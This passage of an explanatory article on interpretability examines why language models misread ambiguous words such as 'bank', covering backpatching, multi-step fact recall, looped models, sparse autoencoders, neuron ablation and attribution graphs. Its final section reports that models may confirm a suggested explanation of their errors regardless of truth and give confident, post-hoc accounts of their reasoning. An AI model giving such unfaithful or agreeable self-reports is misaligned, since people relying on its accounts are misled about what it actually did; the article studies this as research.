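Even if the patch works by supplying the right sense, the original error may have had another cause. In the earlier example, "bank" starts at 0.8 for finance and 0.2 for rivers. If the river sense comes too late, "bank" still has those values in layer 10 but reaches 0.35 for finance and 1.1 for rivers by layer 30. Inserting the layer 30 state at layer 10 gives the question a clear river sense.

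The correct sense could instead be too weak at every layer. Suppose only one of the three heads from the earlier example attends to "fishing", so "bank" moves to (0.65, 0.5) by layer 10 and stays there. Backpatching doesn't help, because the state at layer 30 is no better. But doubling the change at layer 10 would move "bank" to (0.5, 0.8), which favours the river sense. Doubling wouldn't help if the sense emerged only after layer 10, because there would be no change at that layer to double.

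The "too weak" and "too late" accounts can describe the same failure. If one head acts by layer 10 and the other two by layer 30, the sense is too weak during the critical window but strong enough afterwards, so backpatching works.

The default sense of "bank" could also be so strong that the cue hardly changes the word's representation in any layer. The late state would then still carry the financial sense, so backpatching it should have no effect or make the error worse. Patching in a state from a prompt without distractors should still help. Finally, the representation of "bank" could reach the river sense early, but the model might still answer from the association between "bank" and "ATM", in which case neither kind of patch should make much difference.

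| Account | Late state from the same prompt | State from a prompt without distractors | Strengthening the early change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sense comes too late | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| The sense is weak at every depth | Little effect | Helps | Helps |
| The default wins outright | No help | Helps | Little effect |
| The answer ignores the sense | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

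Gemma's results fit a mixture of explanations. Patches from prompts without distractors raised its accuracy, which counts against the idea that it usually found the right sense and then failed to use it. Backpatching also helped, so in many failures the later layers probably represented the word better than the earlier ones. But in some failures no layer seemed to contain the right sense, which fits a dominant default sense or a weak cue better than a late cue. Strengthening the early change would help distinguish these explanations, but Lepori and colleagues didn't try it.

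Extra computation may also explain a little of the improvement. Frozen backpatching, which prevents further processing of the inserted state, did worse than ordinary backpatching when the researchers inserted the state at layers 2 and 4, so that processing probably contributed to the gains there.

### The same dispute over two-step facts

Researchers disagree in a similar way about two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The table gives the percentage of failures that Biran and colleagues could correct by backpatching with at least one choice of layers. It shows results separately for patches at the last token of "Imagine" and at the last token of the prompt. The final column gives the number of possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer.

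| Model | Patch at "Imagine" | Patch at last token | Possible layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 42.5 | 496 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4 | 36.1 | 780 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 47.2 | 496 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.3 | 57.8 | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3 | 56.4 | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2 | 61.8 | 630 |

The number of possible pairs doesn't explain the differences well, because Pythia 6.9B has the highest success rate and one of the smallest searches. A model is also less likely to name Yoko Ono by accident than to switch from yes to no. Still, if her name was already almost as likely as the top answer, a fairly arbitrary disturbance could have made it the most likely one.

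Biran and colleagues also report that backpatching kept 100% of the originally correct answers. But they count a question as correct if any choice of layers gives the right answer, so a particular choice could still have made many of these answers wrong.

In their account, the model identifies John Lennon in the lower layers and looks up his spouse in later ones. If it identifies him too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. But in Llama 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" worked most often when the state came from fairly low layers, near where the model first identifies the performer. Many of these patches may have helped the model finish identifying him, rather than moved a finished result down from the top layers.

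In *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026), Liu and colleagues question whether models take the steps in order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that combine two to four facts. Using a Patchscope, they looked for the first layer at which each intermediate answer and the final answer became detectable. If the model works step by step, the first intermediate answer should appear at an earlier layer than the final one.

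In Llama 3, the final answer appeared first in 37% of two-fact questions, 46% of three-fact questions and 70% of four-fact questions, counting only correctly answered questions where the Patchscope detected both answers. The researchers conclude that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including the final answer, and that later attention layers select from them. They think backpatching makes up for weak recall in the early layers, because a late state makes the final answer easier to recall there.

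The evidence for this is mixed. Patchscopes are unreliable in early layers, where they can produce common names of countries or cities that happen to match an answer. After the strictest filtering across the whole dataset, the average gap between the first intermediate answer and the final answer on four-fact questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 in Llama 3. In GPT-J, it was still about four layers, as a step-by-step account would predict.

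Liu and colleagues also tested whether early recall affects the answer. They replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a run in which they had added noise to the question's subject. In GPT-J, doing this in the early layers lowered the probability of the right answer more at the final tokens than at the subject. In Llama 3, it had much less effect at the final tokens than at the subject. Early recall at the final tokens therefore mattered most in GPT-J, although the reversed order was clearest in Llama 3. Liu and colleagues did not run backpatching themselves, so their explanation of it remains untested.

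The argument applies only partly to word senses. A model can't recall from training which bank John walked to, as it can recall Yoko Ono. The answer to "Is it a geographical feature?" depends on whether the prompt mentions a fishing rod or a deposit. At the question's tokens, the model could associate "fishing" directly with geography without using "bank", but backpatching changed only the state of "bank", so its benefit must have passed through that token. The argument's caution still applies, though, since a late state may help by strengthening a weak signal even if the model doesn't normally determine the sense before processing the question.

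A third explanation concerns where the model stores its knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact by itself, but only some of them as part of two-step questions. The model answered new two-step questions if their second fact had appeared in such questions during training. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the model trained.

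In these questions, the model had the intermediate answer by layer 5, but its upper layers had never learned to use that answer to look up the second fact. For single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. When the researchers trained just the upper layers to look up facts from intermediate answers, without using any new two-step questions, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially.

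This matters for backpatching because moving a late state to an earlier layer could work by giving it to layers that have the knowledge needed to use it. The original problem would then be that the upper layers lack that knowledge, even if the intermediate answer had reached other tokens in time. The same could happen with "bank" if only the lower layers can connect a riverside with the absence of cash machines. It is less likely for Lepori and colleagues' questions, which are about the sense itself.

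### Written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, its early layers can use results from its late layers, because every layer can use the words the model has already written. If the sense of "bank" settles only in layer 24, but the model uses that sense to write "John is fishing, so he is beside a river", then the early layers can use it too as the model continues.

Written reasoning often helps a great deal. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiment, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on maths problems from 8.7% to 84.6%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 19.8% to 89.2%. Biran and colleagues expect it to work far better than backpatching for getting correct answers to two-step questions.

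Reasoning also helps with difficult grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences like the one in its title. On hard questions about the most complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% when the events were plausible, and from 15.6% to 60.8% when they weren't. But on questions of medium difficulty about the simplest implausible sentences, reasoning lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 82.5%.

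These gains fit both the race hypothesis and its rivals. Writing out the sense strengthens a weak signal, gives later tokens an explicit alternative to the default, and makes the model more likely to use that sense. Liu and colleagues likewise say that written steps help early layers recall the answer. The success of written reasoning therefore can't show why the direct answer failed.

The content of the model's reasoning is more informative. If a model answers yes to the ATM question without reasoning but correctly describes a riverside when it reasons, it can evidently use the cue, and it probably failed when computing the answer directly. If it writes that John is at a financial bank, the extra steps will only build on the mistake. In the experiment that gave Mandarin words new meanings, reasoning stopped GPT-5.5 from wrongly using them but made two Qwen models more likely to do so. If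 reasoning merely gave late senses more time, it should seldom make such errors more likely.

### Recurrent and looped models

Lepori and colleagues suggest recurrent connections as a remedy, which could solve the timing problem without written reasoning by letting late results re-enter early layers. One design is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. If "bank" takes on the river sense near the end of the first pass, the question's tokens can use that meaning from the start of the second.

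Zhang and colleagues tried this with their invented facts. They made the lower four and upper four layers share parameters, so the model went through one set of four layers twice. It then learned to answer every type of two-step question, including those the ordinary model had failed. But sharing parameters also gives the upper layers all the knowledge of the lower ones, so the result supports the explanation about misplaced knowledge at least as well as the one about timing.

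Extra computation alone doesn't explain such gains. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that an earlier looped model succeeded on questions of this kind when its training data had about 6.8 two-step facts for every single fact, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer with the same amount of computation failed. But the paper's own looped model also failed when the data had only two or four two-step sentences per single fact, which suggests that recurrence makes a solution possible but the model still has to learn it.

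Other experiments found similar limits. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped model used its second pass to combine facts but was still far from perfect, especially on combinations unlike those in its training data. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that extra passes let models follow longer chains of facts than they had trained on, although "latent overthinking" limited them on the most complex chains. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested larger language models and found that more passes helped much more with subjects that need reasoning than with those that mainly need knowledge. So looping should do little for a model that never learned a rare sense of a word.

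Some methods add backward connections to existing models. *Back Attention* (2025) introduces a method that lets a token in a lower layer draw on the higher-layer states of other tokens after a first pass. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, this substantially improved accuracy on questions that combine several facts. *Auto-Patching* (2025) instead uses a classifier to choose which hidden states to patch, and reports better results on two-step questions. The classifier chooses without knowing the right answer, so these gains don't depend on trying many patches and keeping the one that works.

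Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, tested a design that is especially close to what the race hypothesis calls for. They connected the later layers of each token to the earlier layers of the next one:

$$h_l^{(i)} = \mathrm{Layer}_l^{(i)} + \alpha\, D\!\left(h_s^{(i-1)}\right), \qquad s > l$$

Here Layer is the ordinary output of layer *l* for token *i*, *D* is a learned linear transformation, and α sets the strength of the connection. The added term comes from a higher layer *s* of the previous token. With a connection from the top layer to the bottom one, the longest path through a 42-layer model given 20 tokens grows from 42 layers to 840, but the model can no longer process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel.

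The researchers added these connections to small Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned them alongside ordinary versions with a similar number of trainable parameters. One task was to determine whether a string of up to 70 digits contained an odd number of 1s. The ordinary Qwen-3-1.7B got 53.78% right, barely better than chance, while the version with backward connections got 100%. Across the tasks, which also included arithmetic and school maths problems, the gains ranged from 0.9% to over 10%.

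Since the connections add very little computation, this is good evidence that the fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can do in one pass. It is weaker evidence that this limit explains why models misread "bank", because the researchers didn't test word senses. The question about John also needs only two steps, while counting 1s can require a long chain of updates.

In the prompt about John, such a connection would pass the late state of "bank" to the full stop after it. The question's tokens could then get the river sense from the full stop in an early layer. But the connections could also strengthen the river sense at "bank", because "the" could pass on late information about fishing, so an improvement might not come from earlier access. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train a model with all the connections and then keep only the one from "bank" to the full stop.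 If that connection alone corrected the answer, timing would be the likely cause, because the state of "bank" would be the same as in a run with no connections.

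## Finding out what went wrong in a single case

Suppose a model is told that John is going fishing, and it answers "Yes" when asked whether he can use an ATM at the bank. Average results over many prompts don't explain why it gave that answer. Four of the causes discussed so far could produce it: the information about fishing never reached the model's representation of "bank"; the information arrived but didn't override the default sense; the model settled on the riverside sense only after it had used "bank" to process the question; or it settled on that sense in time, but its answer didn't depend on it.

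A researcher with access to the model's hidden states could try to tell these causes apart. This requires an open model, or help from the company that runs a closed one. The procedure below combines published methods, but nobody seems to have run the whole procedure on this prompt, so the results given are predictions.

### Preparing the comparison

The researcher first measures how strongly the model prefers its wrong answer, using the scores (logits) at the last token of the prompt:

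$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{No})$$

The next step is to look for a similar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "John is fishing in the river, so he sits down on the muddy bank", followed by the same question. If the model also answers yes here, the sense of "bank" is probably not the problem, and the model may just tend to answer yes. Asking whether John can post a parcel there would help check for that tendency.

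Suppose *m* is 2 for the failed prompt and −3 for the correct one, and that altering a hidden state in the failed run lowers it to −1. The alteration has then closed this share of the gap:

$$r = \frac{m_{\text{failed}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{failed}} - m_{\text{correct}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{2-(-3)} = 0.6$$

With these numbers, the answer changes to "No" once *r* passes 0.4. A smaller value would still show that the alteration had some effect.

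A researcher can run a useful test without access to hidden states by keeping the sentence about John and replacing the ATM question with each of the direct questions from the question-pair test, "Is it a geographical feature?" and "Is it a financial institution?" The causal mask keeps the hidden states of "bank" identical in all three prompts. If the model answers both direct questions correctly, the sentence gave it enough to identify a riverside, and it may have failed to use that information when answering the ATM question. This isn't proof, because the model may have combined "fishing" and "bank" only while processing the direct questions.

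### Telling the four causes apart

To follow the sense of "bank" through the layers, the researcher can use the method that Başar and colleagues applied to "may" and "must", with one average hidden state for financial sentences and another for riverside ones. The cue has to come before "bank" in all of them. A score for each layer *l* then shows which average the failed prompt's hidden state *h* is closer to:

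$$s_l = \lVert h_l - \mu_l^{\text{finance}} \rVert^2 - \lVert h_l - \mu_l^{\text{river}} \rVert^2$$

A positive score means the state is closer to the riverside average. The table uses the two-number example from earlier sections, and we again assume that the question reads the word in layers 8 to 20.

| Cause | Finance and river at layer 10, then at layer 30 | Intervention that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
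|---|---|---|---|
| The cue never reached "bank" | 0.8 and 0.2, then the same | Making heads at "bank" attend to "fishing" gives "No" | Cutting "bank" off from "fishing" changes its sense score |
| The default sense won | 0.65 and 0.5, then the same | Weakening the financial part of "bank" in layers 8 to 20 gives "No" | The river value is larger at some layer, or weakening finance has no effect |
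| The sense settled too late | 0.8 and 0.2, then 0.35 and 1.1 | Backpatching the layer 30 state to layer 10 gives "No" | A late state of "bank" from a prompt without the cue works as well |
| The answer didn't use the sense | 0.35 and 1.1, then the same | Inserting a financial state at "bank" leaves *m* unchanged | Inserting that state raises *m* |

The researcher can test whether information from the cue "fishing" reached "bank" by blocking attention to "fishing" from "bank" and from the words between them, then checking whether the score of "bank" changes. The blocking experiment by Lepori and colleagues can't show this because they blocked attention to the cue from every other token, including those in the question. If the information didn't reach "bank", the obvious attention heads to redirect towards "fishing" are those that usually connect nouns with their cues.

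A strong enough push towards the river sense could correct the answer whether the default outweighed the cue or the cue never reached "bank". Correcting the answer by weakening the financial part of "bank" is therefore good evidence for a dominant default only if the blocking test has shown that "fishing" affected the word.

To test whether a sense settles too late, the researcher can use the no-cue control from the previous section, which backpatches the late state of "bank" from "John is going out, so he walks over to the bank". If that state also corrects the answer, the benefit of backpatching has little to do with the riverside sense.

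The last row of the table depends on finding no effect, but there could also be no effect because the inserted state didn't carry a financial sense. The researcher can check by making the same insertion before "Is it a geographical feature?" If that answer changes to no while the ATM answer stays the same, the insertion worked and the model didn't use the inserted sense to answer the ATM question. The full stop after "bank" may hold a copy of the old sense, so the researcher needs to replace its state too.

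Real failures may combine several causes. Backpatching might close 0.4 of the gap and weakening finance 0.5, but the sum of these shares may not mean anything, since either change could make the other unnecessary. The small models that Regneri and colleagues trained on artificial homonyms would be a good test of the whole procedure. The researchers know which original word each "structalade" replaced, so the sense labels contain no human disagreement.

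### Sparse autoencoders

A single score compares only two senses. Sparse autoencoders, which Hanna and Mueller used on garden-path sentences, give a more detailed description. They write a hidden state as a weighted sum of features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(h) \ge 0$$

Each *dᵢ* is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, *fᵢ* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity:

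$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

Here *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and a larger λ gives fewer active features. Ideally, one feature would respond to "bank" when it means a riverside and another when it means a financial institution.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features separate word senses in GPT-2 small. They used 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context data. In half the pairs, the target word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half its meaning differs. For each pair, they compared the target word's most active feature in the two sentences. This feature should be the same for "space" in a jungle and "space" between someone's teeth, but different for the "space" where astronauts walk.

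They also used the logit lens to see which tokens a feature promotes. The table lists the top four for each sense, some of which are fragments of words.

| Word | Sense | Tokens the feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| space | the universe | flight, plane, shuttle, gravity |
| space | a gap or area | Layout, occupied, spaces, vacated |
| save | keep money or resources | Save, ulative, luc, Saving |
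| save | store data | eLL, Cache, TOR, Marcos |
| ball | a dance | oons, istics, oon, antine |
| ball | an object used in sport | handler, player, ball, wright |

The features for "space" fit its two senses well, although "shuttle" also ranked sixth for the gap sense. The fit is less clear for "save". For the dance sense of "ball", the top tokens mostly complete other words, such as "balloons" and "ballistics". The researchers connect "park", which ranked fifth, with a social gathering, but it more likely completes "ballpark".

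Accuracy across all the pairs rose as the autoencoders got larger, then levelled off at roughly 49,000 features, or about 64 for each number in the hidden state. Two newer designs, developed to reconstruct states better with fewer active features, separated senses less well than the standard one, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better account of word sense.

Minegishi and colleagues also conclude that deeper layers and attention contribute most to telling senses apart. They base this on specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs whose top features differ. Specificity can mislead, because a method that picked a new feature at random for every sentence would score almost 100%, but it would get nearly every same-meaning pair wrong, so its overall accuracy would be about 50%. The autoencoder trained on attention output had higher specificity than the others but scored lower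 on a measure that also depends on recognising when the meaning is the same. Its features may vary more from sentence to sentence regardless of meaning.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer and larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that autoencoder features overlapped less across parts of speech than the raw numbers in a hidden state. Of the 80 most active numbers for each of four parts of speech, about 38% were common to all four, compared with 18% of the most active features. This shows that autoencoders can separate broad categories, but not that they can separate the two senses of John's "bank", which are both nouns.

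### When a neuron responds to the word itself

A neuron, one of the units inside a feed-forward block, may be active for both a lender and a riverside. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tests whether many of these neurons respond to the word "bank" whatever it means. This would be a simpler explanation than the one researchers often assume, that such a neuron combines two unrelated concepts because the model has too few neurons to give each its own.

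They compared how similar the neurons' activity was for pairs of words in four conditions. The pairs had the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings. From these similarities *M*, they calculated how much more a shared word contributes than a shared meaning:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

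A positive value means that the shared word matters more than the shared meaning. Across 407 ambiguous words, the value was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word itself mattered less by the final layer. In the largest model, average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

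In the failed prompt about John, "bank" will therefore share many active neurons with "bank" in a sentence about loans, even if the model has read it correctly. The overlap is evidence that the model misread the word only if it is larger than the overlap with "bank" in a sentence that is clearly about a river.

Sparse autoencoders don't remove this problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded similarly to both of its senses. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. One feature responded to 232 ambiguous words regardless of their sense, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label described it as responding to adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale. So a label alone is weak evidence that a feature active at "bank" represents finance.

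### Removing the neurons for one sense

To find neurons that do distinguish senses, Ait Hou and Hwa divided the difference between a neuron's average activity for the two senses by its spread:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

They called neurons above 2 "sense-selective" and active neurons below 0.5 "sense-blind". In nearly every layer they report, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

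A researcher who studies a single word could easily find such neurons by luck. If activity is normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons would score above 2 by chance with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% with ten. Ait Hou and Hwa had 5 to 15 sentences per sense, about ten on average. It is safer to choose the neurons with one set of sentences and test them with another.

The researchers then ablated different groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 by replacing each neuron's activity at the ambiguous word with its average. The table shows how this changed perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, for 53 words.

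| Neurons ablated | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for sense B mainly damaged sense B, and damaged it far more than any other ablation did. The result for sense A is less convincing, because random ablation changed its perplexity slightly more than removing the neurons for sense A did, though in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that sense-selective ablation was 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ablation, but that figure averages the two senses and comes mostly from sense B. For sense A alone, the ratio is about 2.8, and it falls to about 2 when the comparison is with random ablation.

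The paper reports the result for "bank" without figures. Ablating the neurons selective for the financial institution made the model worse at predicting financial sentences but didn't affect its performance on riverside sentences. Ablating sense-blind neurons had a negligible effect on both. The paper gives no comparison with random ablation for "bank" alone, so the averages in the table are the best guide to how large the difference might be.

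The same ablation could test whether the default financial sense of "bank" contributed to the error in the failed prompt. It probably did if ablating the financial neurons at "bank" changed the answer to "No" and ablating as many random neurons didn't. The contrast may be weaker in larger models. Ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the comparison groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

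### Information that is present but not used

A classifier might identify the riverside sense from the hidden state of "bank" with perfect accuracy even if the model doesn't use that information. The classifier learns its own way to combine the numbers in that state, and the model's later layers may combine them differently. In the two-number example, "bank" might have a value of 0.35 for finance and 1.1 for rivers. If every head that attends to the word copies only the finance value, the river value has no effect on the answer.

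In Ait Hou and Hwa's results, the two measures differed widely. A classifier identified the sense from the sense-selective neurons with 91% accuracy. When the researchers ablated such neurons, GPT-2's own accuracy at predicting words that fit the sense fell by only 8 percentage points, from 73%. Other neurons presumably carried much of the same information. On another dataset, a classifier reached 84% even with the sense-blind neurons, although part of that may be because one sense was more common than the other.

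A classifier's score can also reflect the structure of its data. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict properties of words, such as what category a thing belongs to, from BERT's starting vectors. When they replaced the correct categories with random ones, the score on one dataset fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Shuffling all the properties lowered it to 0.10, but completely random values gave 0.01, so some of the score came from how the properties were distributed rather than what they meant. A researcher who trains a classifier on "bank" should therefore train another on shuffled sense labels and compare their scores.

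The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, comes closer to measuring what a model could use. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's final hidden states, both at that token and at later ones. It then averages over a thousand prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

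Multiplying the hidden state of "bank" by this matrix and then applying the output matrix gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce. The list might favour "river" or "money". This suits a question about "bank" better than the ordinary logit lens does, because the estimate includes later tokens as well as the next one.

But the results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In a model like Gemma-2-9B, where the critical window seems to end near layer 20 of 42, that would leave only about six readable layers in the window. The average over many prompts also shows what a state usually does, which may differ from what it did in John's case.

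The same paper describes a more direct test, in which the researchers swap the values for two words within a hidden state and leave the rest unchanged. Swapping the values for "river" and "money" at "bank" would alter much less than replacing the whole vector, so a change in the ATM answer would be easier to attribute to the sense of "bank". As with other patches, the result would show that the model can use the information, but not that it normally does.

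### Attribution graphs

Each of these methods examines one place in the model at a time, whereas an attribution graph shows many steps together. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper, builds such graphs by replacing the feed-forward blocks with a more readable approximation. The graph shows which features activated which others on a particular prompt, and how they contributed to the output. An ideal graph for John's prompt would connect "fishing" to a riverside feature at "bank", and that feature to "No".

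The first of those connections depends on attention. A later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes how to calculate what each attention head contributes to a connection, and calls this a major improvement on the original graphs. In 2026, the interpretability website Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention components for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

A search found no attribution graph of an ambiguous word in a text model. Scott and colleagues call this kind of tracing a natural next step after their work on ambiguous words.

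The closest example is from *DifFRACT* (2026), which traced the word "bat" through an image generator. When the context made the meaning clear, the graph contained features for either wings and darkness or sport and equipment. For the prompt "a bat", features for both the animal and the baseball bat were active, but the model drew a flying bat all five times because the baseball sense had too little influence to appear in the picture.

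When the researchers amplified features such as "batter" and "glove", the baseball sense appeared in 33% of 30 images, and in 70% at a higher strength. The features can therefore influence the result, although amplifying them this strongly may push the model well outside its normal range. A graph for John's prompt would need the same kind of test, because its connections are estimates from an approximate copy of the model. Neuronpedia describes attribution graphs as hypotheses that researchers should test with interventions.

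### The model's own explanation

Asking the model why it said yes would be much easier, but its answer might not identify the cause. It might say that it had taken "bank" to mean a financial institution. That explanation would sound reasonable under all four causes, and it would be false if the yes hadn't depended on the word's sense at all.

As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains, a model produces an explanation of its answer in a further computation that starts from the answer it has already given. This computation is not guaranteed to use the hidden states that led to the answer, and the model could construct a plausible story from the answer alone. An omission is just as hard to interpret, because an explanation that never mentions fishing may or may not have drawn on that cue.

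Asking a model "Did you overlook the fishing?" adds another problem, because models may tend to confirm a suggested explanation whether or not it is true, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. A model can also describe itself correctly without observing itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

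Lee (2026) shows in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* that a fluent explanation can reveal little about a model's judgement. Six models had to match three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. After each attempt, Lee revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet when it saw the answers without background information, it got only 23% of the matches right, below the 33% expected from guessing. It reported 88% confidence on average in those trials.

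The study used only three texts and didn't examine the models' hidden states. DeepSeek's explanation may have been correct, since formal writing could have led it to guess an older author. But the model could also have inferred that explanation from the correct matches it had just seen. Similarly, a user who objects that John is at a riverbank gives the model enough information to explain the error convincingly.

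Training can make self-reports more accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their own internal representations and mechanisms. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares two versions of a model that learned the same task, only one of which described its behaviour faithfully, and uses ablation and other interventions to look for the internal difference between them.

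A researcher could run a similar comparison with "bank" by causing the wrong answer on purpose, blocking attention to "fishing" in some runs and inserting the internal state for the financial sense at "bank" in others. The researcher would then ask the model to explain each error. If the explanations didn't vary with the cause, they wouldn't help diagnose an ordinary failure.
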